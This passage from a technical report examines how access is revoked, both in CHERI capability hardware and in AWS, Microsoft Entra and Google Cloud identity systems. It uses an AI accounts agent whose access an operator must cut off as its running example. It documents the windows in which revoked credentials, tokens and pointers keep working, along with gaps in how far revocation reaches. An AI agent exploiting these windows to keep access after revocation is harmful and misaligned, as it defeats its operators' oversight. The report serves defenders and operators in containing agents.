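3. When the quarantine is large enough, the allocator asks the operating-system kernel for a sweep.
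4. The kernel goes through every capability the process can use and looks up its lower bound in the bitmap. If it finds a mark, it clears the capability's tag.
5. Once the sweep is complete, the allocator can reuse the block.

The kernel looks up the lower bound because a C program may legitimately move a pointer's address outside its block. Moving the lower bound outside the block would make the capability useless. Researchers have formally verified this property for Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor.

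One bit for every 16 bytes (128 bits) adds 1/128 to the size of the heap. For a heap of 8 GiB, or $2^{33}$ bytes, the bitmap takes up

$$\frac{2^{33}}{16} = 2^{29}\ \text{bits} = 2^{26}\ \text{bytes} = 64\ \text{MiB}.$$

Sweeping after every `free()` would be far too slow, so the allocator waits until it has a batch of freed memory. In the policy that Filardo and colleagues tested, a sweep starts when the quarantine exceeds a quarter of the total heap and holds at least 8 MiB. With an 8 GiB heap, 2 GiB can sit idle in quarantine while the program uses the other 6 GiB. A lower threshold would waste less memory and revoke pointers sooner, but require more sweeps.

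### Sweeping while the program runs

The simplest way to sweep is to stop the program until the sweep is finished, as the earlier design CHERIvoke did. The original Cornucopia swept in the background, then paused the program to recheck every page of memory to which the program had written capabilities during the sweep. When Filardo and colleagues rebuilt Cornucopia on Morello, the median pause was as long as 30 milliseconds for programs that use a lot of memory.

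Cornucopia Reloaded avoids the second search by checking pages before the program can load capabilities from them. Morello has a "generation" bit in each processor core and one for each page in the page table, the kernel's record of pages. Normally the bits all match. To start a sweep, the kernel briefly stops the program, clears any marked capabilities in the processor's registers, and flips the bit in each core, so the pages' bits no longer match. If the program tries to load a capability from a page whose bit doesn't match, the processor interrupts it, and the kernel cleans the page, updates the page's bit and lets the load continue. This check is called a load barrier. A background thread cleans the remaining pages.

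As a result, the program cannot load a capability that the allocator had marked before the sweep began, even if the background thread has barely started. Any capability the program writes to memory has already passed the check, so the sweep needs to visit each page only once.

The kernel also has to search its own memory. Programs pass it pointers when they request work such as reading a file, and it may hold these pointers for some time before returning them. The held pointers are carriers, like the refund jobs in the accounts agent's queue, because if a sweep missed one, the kernel could return a revoked pointer to the program. Filardo and colleagues complete or abort every request in progress and search each part of the kernel that stores pointers. They call this method "inelegant and invasive" and blame it for some of the longest delays.

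The allocator uses an epoch counter to decide when it can reuse a block. The kernel raises the counter once at the start of a sweep and again at the end, so the counter is odd while a sweep is running. A block freed while the counter is even can leave quarantine once the counter has risen by two. A block freed during a sweep has to wait until the counter has risen by three, because the current sweep may have passed over a pointer to the block before the allocator marked the block.

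On Morello, the pauses usually lasted tens of microseconds for single-threaded programs, and the median was 323 microseconds for a server test using gRPC, a system for calls between programs. Despite these short pauses, two memory-intensive programs from the SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks, omnetpp and xalancbmk, ran 23.1% and 29.4% slower with revocation than without it. With revocation, the gRPC server also handled about 13% fewer requests, and the slowest 0.1% of requests took nearly ten times as long.

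Filardo and colleagues have added the system to CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI processors. CheriBSD's *Userlevel heap temporal memory safety (experimental)* describes the system. Kurd's *MMU based revocation* (2026) reports that the processor company Codasip is porting the system to Linux on RISC-V processors with CHERI.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Cornucopia Reloaded guarantees that if the allocator marks a block before a sweep starts, no capability to that block remains when the sweep ends. The allocator does not reuse the block until then, so a stale pointer can never reach the memory after it has been reallocated. The pointer may still reach the old block until the sweep ends, so the system prevents use after reallocation but not use after free.

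The CheriBSD tutorial *Heap temporal memory safety* demonstrates the gap between freeing memory and revoking access to it. Its sample program frees a block and then uses it without crashing. When the reader adds a call to `malloc_revoke()`, which forces a sweep before the faulty access, the program crashes as it should.

How long the gap lasts depends on how quickly the program frees memory. In Filardo and colleagues' tests, a PostgreSQL database server triggered nearly 15 sweeps per second, while one of the SPEC programs averaged one every 16 seconds. A program that frees very little may never trigger one. The tutorial lists a process, seatd, that has quarantine switched on but has never triggered a sweep, so any stale pointers it had would still work.

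Filardo and colleagues consider the gap acceptable in exchange for speed, because an attacker who exploits a stale pointer usually wants to reach whatever the allocator puts in the block next, and the quarantine prevents that. But Wang and colleagues, who have proposed several of the designs below, argue that attackers can also exploit stale pointers before reallocation. Gülmez and colleagues add that the delay hides programming errors. With its default settings, Cornucopia detected none of the use-after-free bugs in a standard set of flawed test programs.

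Filardo and colleagues' argument is reasonable for memory safety, but weaker if the aim is to revoke a permission. An operator who revokes a parser's access to an invoice wants the parser to stop reading it, but the parser can continue until the sweep ends. The operator's software can reduce this exposure by overwriting the invoice before freeing it and then forcing a sweep. In the gRPC test, the background part of a sweep took about 86 milliseconds. Gülmez and colleagues found that sweeping on every `free()` added too much overhead, but an operator who revokes access a few times a day could easily tolerate a sweep each time.

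### CHERIoT's load filter

CHERIoT, a CHERI platform for small embedded devices, checks the bitmap that marks freed memory every time a program loads a capability. If the capability points to freed memory, the processor clears its tag as it enters the register. Filardo and colleagues say that freed objects become inaccessible immediately. CHERIoT still needs quarantine and sweeps, because the old capabilities remain in memory and would pass the check again if the allocator removed the mark. Sweeps take just over 3 milliseconds on the demonstration device, which has 512 KiB of memory and runs at 20 MHz.

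A filter like this needs a bitmap that the processor can read almost instantly. CHERIoT uses one bit for every 8 bytes of heap, so even if the heap filled the demonstration device's memory, the bitmap would take only 8 KiB, which fits in the fast memory next to the processor core. The 64 MiB bitmap for an 8 GiB heap would not fit there. Gülmez and colleagues therefore consider the method suitable only for devices with limited memory.

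CHERIoT also lets a program free a block only if it presents the same allocation capability that it used to obtain the block. A tool that merely borrows a buffer therefore cannot revoke everyone else's access by freeing it.

### The designs of 2026

Five designs from 2026 bring immediate revocation to larger processors. In each, any pointer to a block of heap memory stops working as soon as the program frees that block. All five require hardware changes and were tested on CHERI-Toooba, a processor design that runs on a reprogrammable chip.

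PICASSO reintroduces a small part of the table that CHERI's designers avoided. The allocator gives each new block an identifier, or "colour", and stores it in the type field of the block's capability. Copies inherit the colour. The table has one bit per colour, which the processor checks on every access through a coloured capability. To free a block, the allocator changes its colour's bit, and every copy of the capability stops working. As with the switch inside a forwarder, nobody has to find the holders. Since no stale pointer works, the allocator can reuse the memory immediately.

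With 21 bits for the colour, PICASSO has $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, identifiers per process, and the table takes up 256 KiB regardless of heap size. Gülmez and colleagues tested it on 1,385 programs with use-after-free or double-free bugs. It detected every bug and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. On a single-core processor, the SPEC programs ran about 5% slower with PICASSO and 11% slower with Cornucopia Reloaded. The slowdown on omnetpp, which makes about 130 million allocations, was 38% with PICASSO and 268% with Cornucopia. These tests overstate how much Cornucopia would slow programs on a normal computer, because a single core has to stop the program to sweep. With a second core, Cornucopia's slowdown on omnetpp fell to 90%, and Filardo and colleagues measured 23.1% on Morello with different inputs.

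Wang, Rugg and colleagues (2026) expect a central table to become a bottleneck when several cores share it, so *CHERI-D* instead stores an 8-bit number beside each block, often in space the allocator would otherwise waste. The number lies just outside the program's bounds, so the program cannot change it. Each capability carries a copy, and the processor compares the two on every access. Freeing a block advances the number in memory, so old capabilities no longer match.

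CHERI-D covers only blocks of up to 4 KiB. In its faster mode, if a program writes through a stale pointer, the processor silently cancels the write, but a read that follows closely may still receive the value. Software can choose a slower mode that prevents this. The designers recommend formally proving that their changes preserve CHERI's rule against gaining permissions, but leave the proof to future work.

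*CHERI-D Reincarnate* (Wang, Woodruff and Moore, September 2026) extends the design to blocks of up to 1 GiB and to multicore processors. Each core keeps its own cache of recently used numbers, so after one core frees a block, another may still have the old number cached and accept the stale pointer. This is a propagation delay inside a single chip, where the cores are the enforcement points. PICASSO and the original CHERI-D have similar caches, and their designers tested them only on single cores. CHERI-D Reincarnate removes the cached numbers using the signals that cores already exchange to keep their ordinary caches consistent.

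A different problem arises when a program manages memory in layers. The Apache web server, for example, obtains large blocks from the main allocator and divides them up with its own. If the inner allocator recycles a piece without calling `free()`, Cornucopia does not detect that the piece is out of use. The accounts agent's software would have this problem if it kept a pool of invoice buffers. *PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) has the allocator fill freed memory with "poison" capabilities that make the processor refuse access. The poison contains bounds, which let an outer allocator override what an inner one has poisoned but not the reverse. PoisonCap can also stop programs from reading new memory before they have written to it. It still keeps freed memory in quarantine, but the sweep can identify that memory by its poison, without a bitmap.

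The other designs protect only the heap. A function's local variables are on the stack, and the program reuses their memory after the function returns, so any pointer to them that the function has stored elsewhere becomes stale too. *FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives a function call its own colour and invalidates that colour when the function returns. Programs call functions far more often than they allocate heap memory, so the compiler colours only functions from which a pointer might escape. FRESCO also divides memory into segments, each with its own supply of about two million colours.

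| Design | What it adds to Cornucopia Reloaded | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| PICASSO | Immediate revocation and reuse, through one table per process | SPEC about 5% slower, SQLite 8% slower, PostgreSQL 6.2% fewer transactions per second (one core) |
| CHERI-D | Immediate revocation and reuse for blocks up to 4 KiB, without a central table | Much less sweeping than Cornucopia Reloaded (one core) |
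| CHERI-D Reincarnate | The same for blocks up to 1 GiB and on several cores | SPEC 1.7% slower, SQLite 0.7%, PARSEC (parallel programs) 0.3% |
| PoisonCap | Immediate revocation, including in nested allocators, and protection against reading uninitialised memory | Nothing beyond a version of Cornucopia that also clears memory before reuse |
| FRESCO | Immediate revocation for the heap and the stack | SPEC about 4% slower, SQLite and PostgreSQL roughly 10–14% |

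The figures do not rank the designs fairly, because the designs protect different things and were compared with different baselines. CHERI-D Reincarnate has the lowest percentages but is still a draft.

### When the identifiers run out

PICASSO, CHERI-D and FRESCO all number their allocations, and the supply of numbers is finite. If an allocator ran out and started again from the beginning, an old pointer could match a new block. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension has this weakness because its 4-bit tags allow only 16 values, so it catches stale pointers probabilistically.

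The CHERI designs avoid it by retiring a number until a sweep has removed every capability that carries it. PICASSO starts a sweep when fewer than 1% of its identifiers are free. On omnetpp, each sweep recovered about 80% of the identifiers on average, or roughly 1.7 million. That fits the 76 sweeps Gülmez and colleagues counted over 130 million allocations, compared with 2,792 for Cornucopia. If PICASSO runs out of identifiers, the program cannot allocate more memory until a sweep frees some, unless the allocator falls back to Cornucopia's method for the new blocks, which would then have Cornucopia's gap. Sweeping doesn't help a program that needs more than two million blocks at once, because all of its identifiers are in use. FRESCO's segments are meant to remove this limit.

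In CHERI-D, each block of memory has a supply of 254 numbers. A block that the program recycles a thousand times per second uses them up in about a quarter of a second. The allocator then sets the block's number to 255, which no capability carries, and quarantines the block until the next sweep. Running out of numbers increases memory use and slows the program, but it doesn't reduce safety because stale pointers still fail during the quarantine.

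CHERI-D Reincarnate quarantines the number instead of the block. The block switches to a second number stored next to the first, and the program keeps using the block while the first number waits for a sweep. The block itself goes into quarantine only if both numbers run out before the sweep finishes. Wang, Woodruff and Moore report that a SQLite test caused 267 sweeps under Cornucopia Reloaded and none under their design.

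### When the hardware is at fault

All these guarantees assume that the processor and memory work correctly. CHERI's designers explicitly exclude physical attacks, in which someone disturbs a chip to make it malfunction. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a master's thesis submitted in July 2026, Schreyer simulated such attacks in an emulator by flipping individual bits in memory and making the processor skip some of its checks.

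Each of the four attacks in the thesis needed only one or two well-aimed faults: overflowing a buffer, taking over a program's control flow, changing security-relevant data, and using memory after free. For revocation, the shadow bitmap is an obvious target. If a fault erases the mark on a freed block, the sweep treats stale pointers to the block as valid and leaves their tags in place. Once the allocator reuses the memory, a program can use those pointers to access it, which is the use after reallocation that Cornucopia was supposed to prevent. A flipped bit in PICASSO's table could presumably make a revoked colour valid again.

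Schreyer's counts are lower bounds, because a real attacker cannot hit exactly the right bit every time, as an emulator can. The attacks are also harder on CHERI than on an ordinary processor, where they need no fault at all. Still, software can flip bits without physical access to the machine, using techniques such as Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses neighbouring rows of memory. Other faults happen by accident. Schreyer cites a Mozilla engineer's estimate that flipped bits may have caused about one in twenty of the crashes reported in one week. The thesis recommends error-correcting memory for capabilities and integrity checks on the bitmap, among other measures. An operator who certifies a revocation on CHERI should at least state what kind of memory the machine has.

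Software can break the assumptions too. For convenience, Filardo and colleagues' test version bypassed the access controls on the bitmap. It also sometimes mishandled memory shared between two processes. They said in 2024 that they had either fixed each sharing bug or acknowledged that it needed fixing.

### What CHERI can revoke for an agent

CHERI is most useful to an operator whose agent runs untrusted tool code on the operator's own machine. The operator's software can give each tool access to only the memory it needs. CHERI can also seal capabilities so that a tool can call into another isolated part of the program without being able to read that part's memory. This makes forwarders practical in C, because a tool cannot compute a pointer to the object behind a forwarder.

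To take an invoice away from the parser under Cornucopia Reloaded, the software would overwrite and free the block that holds it, then force a sweep. CheriBSD has a command that displays a process's epoch counter, so the operator can record that a complete sweep ran after the block was quarantined. That record, together with the design's guarantee, is good evidence that no pointer to the block remains, though the parser keeps any data it copied.

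Freeing a block also cuts off everything else that uses it. Filardo and colleagues note that CHERI would need additional software to revoke one branch of a delegation and leave the others. If a fraud checker reads the same invoice as the parser, the operator has to give each a separate copy or forwarder in advance. The sweep also covers only one process, because a CHERI capability has a definite meaning only within one process's memory. If the sub-agent runs as a separate process, the operator must revoke its access by other means.

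The agent's most dangerous permissions are for services outside the machine. CHERI can keep the parser from reading the memory that holds the Google API key, but if the key has already leaked, clearing every capability tag on the computer won't stop Google's servers from accepting it.

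## Revocation in cloud identity and access management

The accounts agent uses its AWS session and Google API key on servers that the company does not run. To revoke them, the operator changes a permissions record in the provider's identity and access management (IAM) system, and the provider sends the change to its servers. How soon a server acts on the change depends first on whether it checks the record at all.

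### Two ways to check a permission

Some services look up the caller's current permissions on every request and use the credential only to establish who is calling. AWS works this way, so once a change to those permissions reaches the server handling the caller's requests, it applies from the next request.

Other services accept a signed token that carries its own permissions and expiry time, usually in a format called JSON Web Token (JWT). An identity service issues the token, and any server that has the identity service's public key can check the signature by itself. This check is fast and works even when the identity service is down. But the server never checks the record, so it accepts the token until it expires, regardless of any later changes to the account. Microsoft Entra ID, which manages sign-ins to Microsoft's cloud services, issues tokens of this kind.

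After revoking a permission stored in the provider's records, the operator waits for the provider to distribute the updated record. If the permission is in a self-contained token, the operator waits for the token to expire, unless the provider has another way to make its servers refuse it.

### How AWS denies a credential it cannot revoke

According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, these credentials stay valid until they expire and "cannot be revoked". Elsewhere, AWS tells customers that they can revoke them. The two statements concern different checks. AWS first uses the credential to identify the caller, then checks what that caller may do. Customers can't make an unexpired credential fail the first check, but AWS repeats the second on every request, so removing the caller's permissions has the same effect as revoking the credential. After that, the credential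 still identifies the accounts agent's session, but AWS refuses every request made with it.

The old credential will work again if someone lifts the denial before the session expires. The operator should therefore leave the denial in place until the last affected session expires, which can take up to 36 hours for some kinds of temporary credential.

The usual denial depends on when AWS issued the credential. When an administrator chooses to revoke a role's active sessions, AWS attaches a policy to the role that amounts to this:

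```
deny   every action on every resource
if     the credential's issue time is earlier than 09:40:30
```

In this example, the administrator pressed the button at 09:40:00. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds ahead because the policy takes time to reach each region, and someone could open or renew a session in the meantime. AWS will refuse a session that the agent opened at 09:10 or 09:40:20, but not one that it opens at 09:45. The cutoff works as an epoch, a value attached to each grant so that raising the minimum accepted value invalidates all older grants. AWS doesn't need a list of sessions because each request carries its credential's issue time.

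Thirty seconds may be too short, since AWS also warns that policy updates can take a few minutes. If the operator removes the agent's right to assume the role during the same incident, the agent's software might still open a session newer than the cutoff before the removal takes effect. A careful operator would therefore revoke the sessions at once, remove the right to assume the role, wait several minutes and revoke the sessions again to move the cutoff forward.

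Deleting a credential outright doesn't take effect immediately either. Leon cites a test by Eduard Agavriloae in which deleted AWS access keys still worked for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. After deleting a key, the operator should check the logs for anything created around that time.

Some AWS credentials fall outside the issue-time policy:

- Long-term keys have no issue time in their requests, so the policy doesn't affect them.
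- Customers cannot revoke the sessions of service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use.
- For roles that come from IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service, the administrator has to revoke sessions in that service.
- Nobody can reduce the permissions of an account's root user, its all-powerful owner identity. The same is true of temporary credentials that the root user creates through two particular calls, and AWS advises against creating them.

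To revoke a role's sessions, the administrator needs permission to write the role's policies. Anyone with that permission could also undo the revocation, so the agent should not have it.

### Denying one session

To stop the agent without also stopping the nightly backup that shares its role, the operator writes a denial whose condition matches the agent's session and no other. AWS attaches several labels to each request that a condition can test:

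| Label | What it identifies | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Issue time | Every temporary credential older than a cutoff | Affects all users of the role |
| User ID | The role together with the name of the session | The name can change when the session assumes another role |
| Source identity | Whoever opened the first session in a chain | Missing unless someone set it at the start |
| Principal's resource name | A user, a role or a federated user | Affects everyone who shares the role, if it names a role |

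The program that assumes a role also chooses the session name, so a denial based on that name is only as reliable as the operator's control over the program. The source identity is more reliable, and AWS customers can require an approved one in the role's trust policy (the rules on who may assume the role). The operator can find a suspicious session's name and source identity in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log.

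None of this would be necessary if the agent and the backup used different roles, because the operator could then deny the agent's whole role without affecting the backup.

### Policies on the resource and across the organisation

The invoice bucket may have a policy of its own, so AWS combines several policies when it decides on a request. Within one AWS account, the outcome is roughly

$$\text{permitted} = (A_{\text{role}} \lor A_{\text{bucket}}) \land \lnot\,(D_{\text{role}} \lor D_{\text{bucket}} \lor D_{\text{org}}),$$

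where each $A$ means that a policy allows the action and each $D$ that a policy explicitly denies it. Deleting the permission from the role makes $A_{\text{role}}$ false, but $A_{\text{bucket}}$ alone is enough to let the request through. An explicit denial in any one place blocks it. This explains two pieces of advice from AWS that seem to conflict. It tells customers to add a denial at any resource whose policy admits the caller, yet it also notes that an explicit denial on the role overrides what the resource allows. The first applies to an operator that has only removed permissions from the role.

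A denial on the bucket is still useful because it stays in effect if someone later edits the role. It may also be the only option when the role belongs to another company's account, which the operator cannot change.

$D_{\text{org}}$ stands for a denial in a service control policy, which limits what anyone can do across all the accounts in an organisation. AWS recommends these policies for single sign-on sessions that outlast the identity used to open them. If an employee opens a 12-hour AWS session at 8 a.m. and the company deletes their identity from its own sign-on system at 9 a.m., AWS will accept the session until 8 p.m., because the deletion doesn't reach AWS. The same would happen with an agent that signs in this way. A service control policy can deny access by that user's name and source identity in every member account at once, so the company doesn't have to delete a role that others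 need.

Service control policies don't apply to the organisation's management account, so the administrator has to attach a matching policy to the roles there. If the user moved between roles without a source identity, AWS suggests revoking all older sessions of every role the user could have moved to, which interrupts everyone else using those roles.

### OAuth token revocation

The accounts agent gets its token for the refund tool through OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a service. An authorization server issues tokens and a resource server, here the refund tool, accepts them. The client often receives both a short-lived access token, which it sends with its requests, and a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

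RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revocation, lets a client report a token to the authorization server so that the server cancels it. According to ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by a German security company, the weakness of this method is that the report never reaches the resource server. What happens next depends on the kind of token:

- An opaque token is a string with no readable content. The resource server has to ask the authorization server what it permits, a step called introspection, and so learns of the revocation.
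- A self-contained token tells the resource server everything it needs. The resource server doesn't ask, and it accepts the revoked token until it expires.

One draft, which expired without becoming a standard, proposed a compromise in which resource servers would regularly download a list of revoked tokens. Revocation would then have been delayed by roughly the interval between downloads.

Because the company hosts the refund tool, it can choose opaque tokens and have the tool introspect the token on every call. If the tool caches each answer for five minutes, a revoked token may work for up to five minutes more. One extra lookup per refund adds little overhead. Microsoft handles far more requests, and says it doesn't offer introspection in Entra because a round trip for every call would add too much overhead. Entra doesn't support RFC 7009 either.

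### Continuous access evaluation in Microsoft Entra

In Entra, an administrator who suspects that someone has stolen an employee's access can disable the account and revoke its refresh tokens. Entra then issues no new access tokens. But an ordinary access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes, and ERNW notes that services will accept an existing one until it expires.

Microsoft first tried making access tokens expire sooner. It reports that this made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use, and still left some risk. It then adopted continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra notifies other Microsoft services when something happens to an account. It introduced CAE for general use in January 2022. A revocation goes like this:

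1. A client, such as Outlook, asks Entra for an access token and signals that it can cope if a service rejects the token early.
2. Entra issues a token, which may last up to 28 hours.
3. An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens, and Entra sends notice of this to the service.
4. The client presents its access token. The service checks the token as usual, finds the revocation notice and refuses the request with a "claim challenge", which tells the client to discard its stored token and get a new one.
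5. The client returns to Entra, which reassesses the account and asks the user to sign in again.

Entra sends these notices when someone deletes or disables an account, changes or resets its password, turns on multifactor authentication for it or revokes its refresh tokens. It also sends one when Microsoft's risk-detection service rates the user as high risk. Microsoft aims for nearly immediate enforcement but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. Restrictions on network location apply at once, because the service has a copy of the rule and can check where each request comes from.

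Changes to group membership take far longer. If the operator removes an agent's account from the group that may read invoices in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, the change may not take effect for up to a day. Changes to Conditional Access, Entra's rules for granting access, can take as long, though Microsoft has cut the delay to two hours in some cases. When a change is urgent, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well.

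### Measured revocation times

ERNW tested CAE on four services by triggering each event three times and sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused one. SharePoint and Teams usually stopped accepting tokens within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took about five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked the user's tokens. Microsoft Graph, an interface programs use to reach many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to five minutes. Services generally took longest to refuse tokens after a high-risk detection, two minutes or more even at the faster services, because Entra first has to calculate the risk.

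All these delays are well inside Microsoft's 15 minutes, but they cover only the time to the first refusal. In some cases a service accepted requests again after it had begun refusing them. ERNW suspects that several servers share one address and pick up the change at different speeds. The real delay could therefore be longer than recorded, and a single refusal does not prove that the revocation is complete.

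Customers cannot see the notices that Entra sends, so ERNW inferred how the system works from its responses. One of Graph's error messages includes "TokenIssuedBeforeRevocationTimestamp", which suggests that Graph, like AWS, compares the token's issue time with a cutoff.

Some events had less effect than their descriptions suggest. A location rule blocked a token outside the company's network without revoking it, so the token still worked inside. When a user already had a high risk rating, a second high-risk event did not revoke the token within 20 minutes. Only an older per-user setting triggered the multifactor event; the Conditional Access rules that most organisations now use instead did not.

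### Which clients and agents CAE covers

Microsoft names Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Graph as services that support CAE. To find others, ERNW requested tokens for 780 Microsoft services and looked for the marker that shows CAE support. Of the 740 tokens it could read, 33 (about 4.5%) had the marker. The tokens for Azure Storage, which holds files, and Azure Key Vault, which holds passwords and keys, did not. If the accounts department kept its invoices in Azure Storage, CAE would not help the department cut off the agent.

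Continuous Access Evaluation now covers more Microsoft services. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) lists Azure DevOps as added in 2025 and Power Platform as added in August 2026. Services outside Microsoft cannot join because Microsoft offers no public interface for doing so, but a company can extend some of the protection to them by routing its traffic through Microsoft's Global Secure Access.

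Even where a service supports CAE, a client gets a CAE token only if it requests one. Microsoft lists recent versions of Outlook, Teams and OneDrive, and the desktop and mobile versions of Office, as able to handle an early rejection, but not Office in a web browser. Support also varies with the combination of client and service. ERNW found that Microsoft's own administration website used ordinary tokens for Graph. CAE does not support guest accounts, and people editing a document together may keep their access until they close it.

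An agent's coverage depends on whose identity it uses. Many agents act under a workload identity, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* sets out a narrower scheme for these:

| | User accounts | Workload identities |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Exchange, SharePoint, Teams, Graph and some others | Graph only |
| Identities | Employees, not guests | Service principals for a company's own applications, not managed identities |
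| Events | Deletion, disabling, password changes, token revocation, multifactor setting, high risk | Deletion, disabling, high risk |

A service principal is an application's identity in one company's directory. A managed identity is one whose credentials Microsoft manages. Managed identities are attractive for agents because developers don't have to store a secret, but CAE does not cover them. Microsoft also excludes managed identities and third-party applications from Conditional Access. An operator that wants fast revocation would have to build its agent as an in-house application, give it a service principal, have it request CAE tokens and send its calls through Graph.

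An agent that acts on behalf of employees may keep its access after its service principal is deleted. Michev (2024), in *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, signed in to Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool for trying out requests, and then deleted the tool's service principal. The token he had obtained still worked for up to 24 hours after it was issued. Blocking the user eventually stopped it. Michev did not establish the cause, but one of his guesses was that deleting a service principal cancels only the tokens a program gets in its own name, not those it gets for a user.

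Microsoft may have changed this behaviour since 2024, but an operator whose agent works through employees' accounts should still revoke those employees' sessions as well as delete the agent's identity. Michev warns that this requires a list of everyone who had granted the program access. Otherwise, he suggests revoking everybody's tokens.

### The argument over 28-hour tokens

Microsoft's answer to the revocation problem includes issuing longer-lasting tokens. It reasons that tokens no longer need to be short-lived to be safe once services respond to events, and that renewing them less often makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture".

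ERNW objects that Entra sends notices for too few kinds of event. Removing a role or a licence, for instance, doesn't trigger one. By default, a thief can also use a stolen token from another network without triggering any event, and the token's longer life then gives the thief more time. Office 365 IT Pros considers Microsoft's position reasonable only if all clients and services use CAE, which they don't.

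A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on coverage. Let $p$ be the share of thefts that lead to an event CAE covers, and suppose that revocation then takes five minutes, or 0.083 hours. In the remaining cases a newly stolen token lasts the full 28 hours. An ordinary token without CAE always lasts up to 1.5 hours. The long token gives a thief less time on average only if

$$0.083\,p + 28\,(1-p) < 1.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{28 - 1.5}{28 - 0.083} \approx 0.95.$$

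So the covered events would have to catch about 95% of thefts. That would be hard because an event such as disabling an account usually happens only after somebody notices the theft.

Administrators can combine CAE with the shorter token lifetime by configuring the sign-in frequency setting in Conditional Access. This is safer than using CAE with 28-hour tokens or using shorter-lived tokens without CAE. ERNW confirmed that configuring the setting returns CAE tokens to a lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, whatever value the administrator chooses. Stability is therefore the only argument for 28-hour tokens. These tokens are also less common than Microsoft's description suggests. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 services that supported CAE issued them.

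ERNW also points out that someone who has stolen a refresh token can request an ordinary access token, to which CAE does not apply. Shortening the lifetime does not prevent this. Revoking the refresh token prevents further requests, but ordinary access tokens already issued remain valid until they expire. ERNW recommends combining CAE with refresh tokens that work only on one device.

An administrator can check whether an agent is getting CAE tokens by filtering Entra's sign-in logs. Michev cautions that one sign-in can produce several entries, that only one of them carries the CAE label, and that this entry may appear under non-interactive sign-ins. The logs show what kind of token Entra issued, but not when each server began to refuse it.

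### Deleted Google API keys

Google's servers check the accounts agent's API key against a record of active keys, so a deleted key should stop working on the next request. Leon, of the security company Aikido, tested this in research published in May 2026. In each of ten trials over two days, he created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests per second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

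After deletion, the keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. In a second experiment, Leon sent requests from three regions simultaneously. During the first minute of one trial, the acceptance rate ranged from 32% to 82% depending on the region. The pattern fits an eventually consistent system, in which all the servers' records will eventually agree but there is no guaranteed time limit.

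Leon saw the same delay in keys for Google's mapping and database services, so it seems to come from the type of credential. Two other types stopped working much sooner after deletion. A newer kind of key for Gemini, Google's AI model, took about one minute, and a service-account key, which identifies a program, took about five seconds. These were only spot checks, but they suggest that Google could revoke the older keys faster.

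Leon says Google first closed his report as "won't fix" because it considered propagation delay a known property of the system, not a security flaw. According to Bitdefender, Google considered the behaviour intended and a fix infeasible. Google reopened the report on 22 May 2026 and gave it P0 status, its highest priority.

Google does not appear to have announced a fix by early October 2026. In late August, Google Cloud's *Creating and managing API keys* still stated that a deleted key "can't be used" and mentioned no delay. Since 19 June, the Gemini API has refused keys that have no restriction on which services they can reach. This limits the damage a leaked key can do but doesn't make deletion any faster.

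Google's software can also lead an operator to believe too early that a key has stopped working. A program that deletes a key receives a reference to the operation and checks its status until Google reports it as done. At that point Google has marked the key as deleted in its records, but some servers may still accept it.

Leon advises operators to allow 30 minutes for the deletion of one of these keys to take effect, and to watch for requests that use the key during that time. The 30 minutes includes a margin because ten trials cannot reveal the longest possible delay. The delay also undermines a common defence, in which a program creates a new key for each job and deletes it afterwards, because the key for a two-minute job could keep working for another 20 minutes.

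Changes to Google Cloud's role-based access policies typically take two minutes to take effect, and "potentially 7 minutes or longer", according to its *Access change propagation* page. Google Cloud also states that changes to a group can take hours, and that removing a member generally takes longer than adding one. Because emergency revocation must be fast, an agent's permissions should come from a policy that names the agent directly, not from its membership of a group.

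These policies can grant access to individual tools. SecurityBrief describes a Google example in which a condition gives a program access to only two named MCP tools on a database server. An operator could withdraw one tool by editing that condition. A condition can also limit access to certain times. If the operator sets an end time when first granting the permission, the servers receive the rule well in advance, so the permission ends without a further update having to reach them.

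*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open, industry-wide standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of someone finding it. According to Leon's measurement, Google's newer Gemini keys come close to that deadline, but its older ones do not.

### From delay to number of calls

A delay of 23 minutes is easier to judge as a number of calls. A program that makes $r$ calls per second can make $N = r \times w$ attempts in a window of $w$ seconds. At two calls per second, 23 minutes allows

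$$N = 2 \times 23 \times 60 = 2{,}760$$

attempts. Not all of them would succeed, because some servers refuse the key early. If the servers accepted half, 1,380 would. The same calculation for the other delays gives:

| Revocation | Window | Attempts at two calls per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google service-account key, as measured | About 5 seconds | 10 |
| Newer Gemini key, as measured | About 1 minute | 120 |
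| Exchange Online with CAE, as measured | Up to about 5 minutes | 600 |
| CAE critical event, Microsoft's stated maximum | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| Older Google API key, longest measured | About 23 minutes | 2,760 |
| Ordinary Entra access token | Up to 90 minutes | 10,800 |
| Entra group change | Up to 1 day | 172,800 |
| 28-hour Entra token with no covered event | Up to 28 hours | 201,600 |

An operator usually can't shorten the window, but it can often limit the rate of calls beforehand. With a limit of one call every ten seconds, 23 minutes allows 138 attempts instead of 2,760. Where each call costs money, a low enough spending limit can also restrict the number of calls, but Bitdefender notes that the caps on Google's higher Gemini billing tiers range from $20,000 to $100,000 or more.

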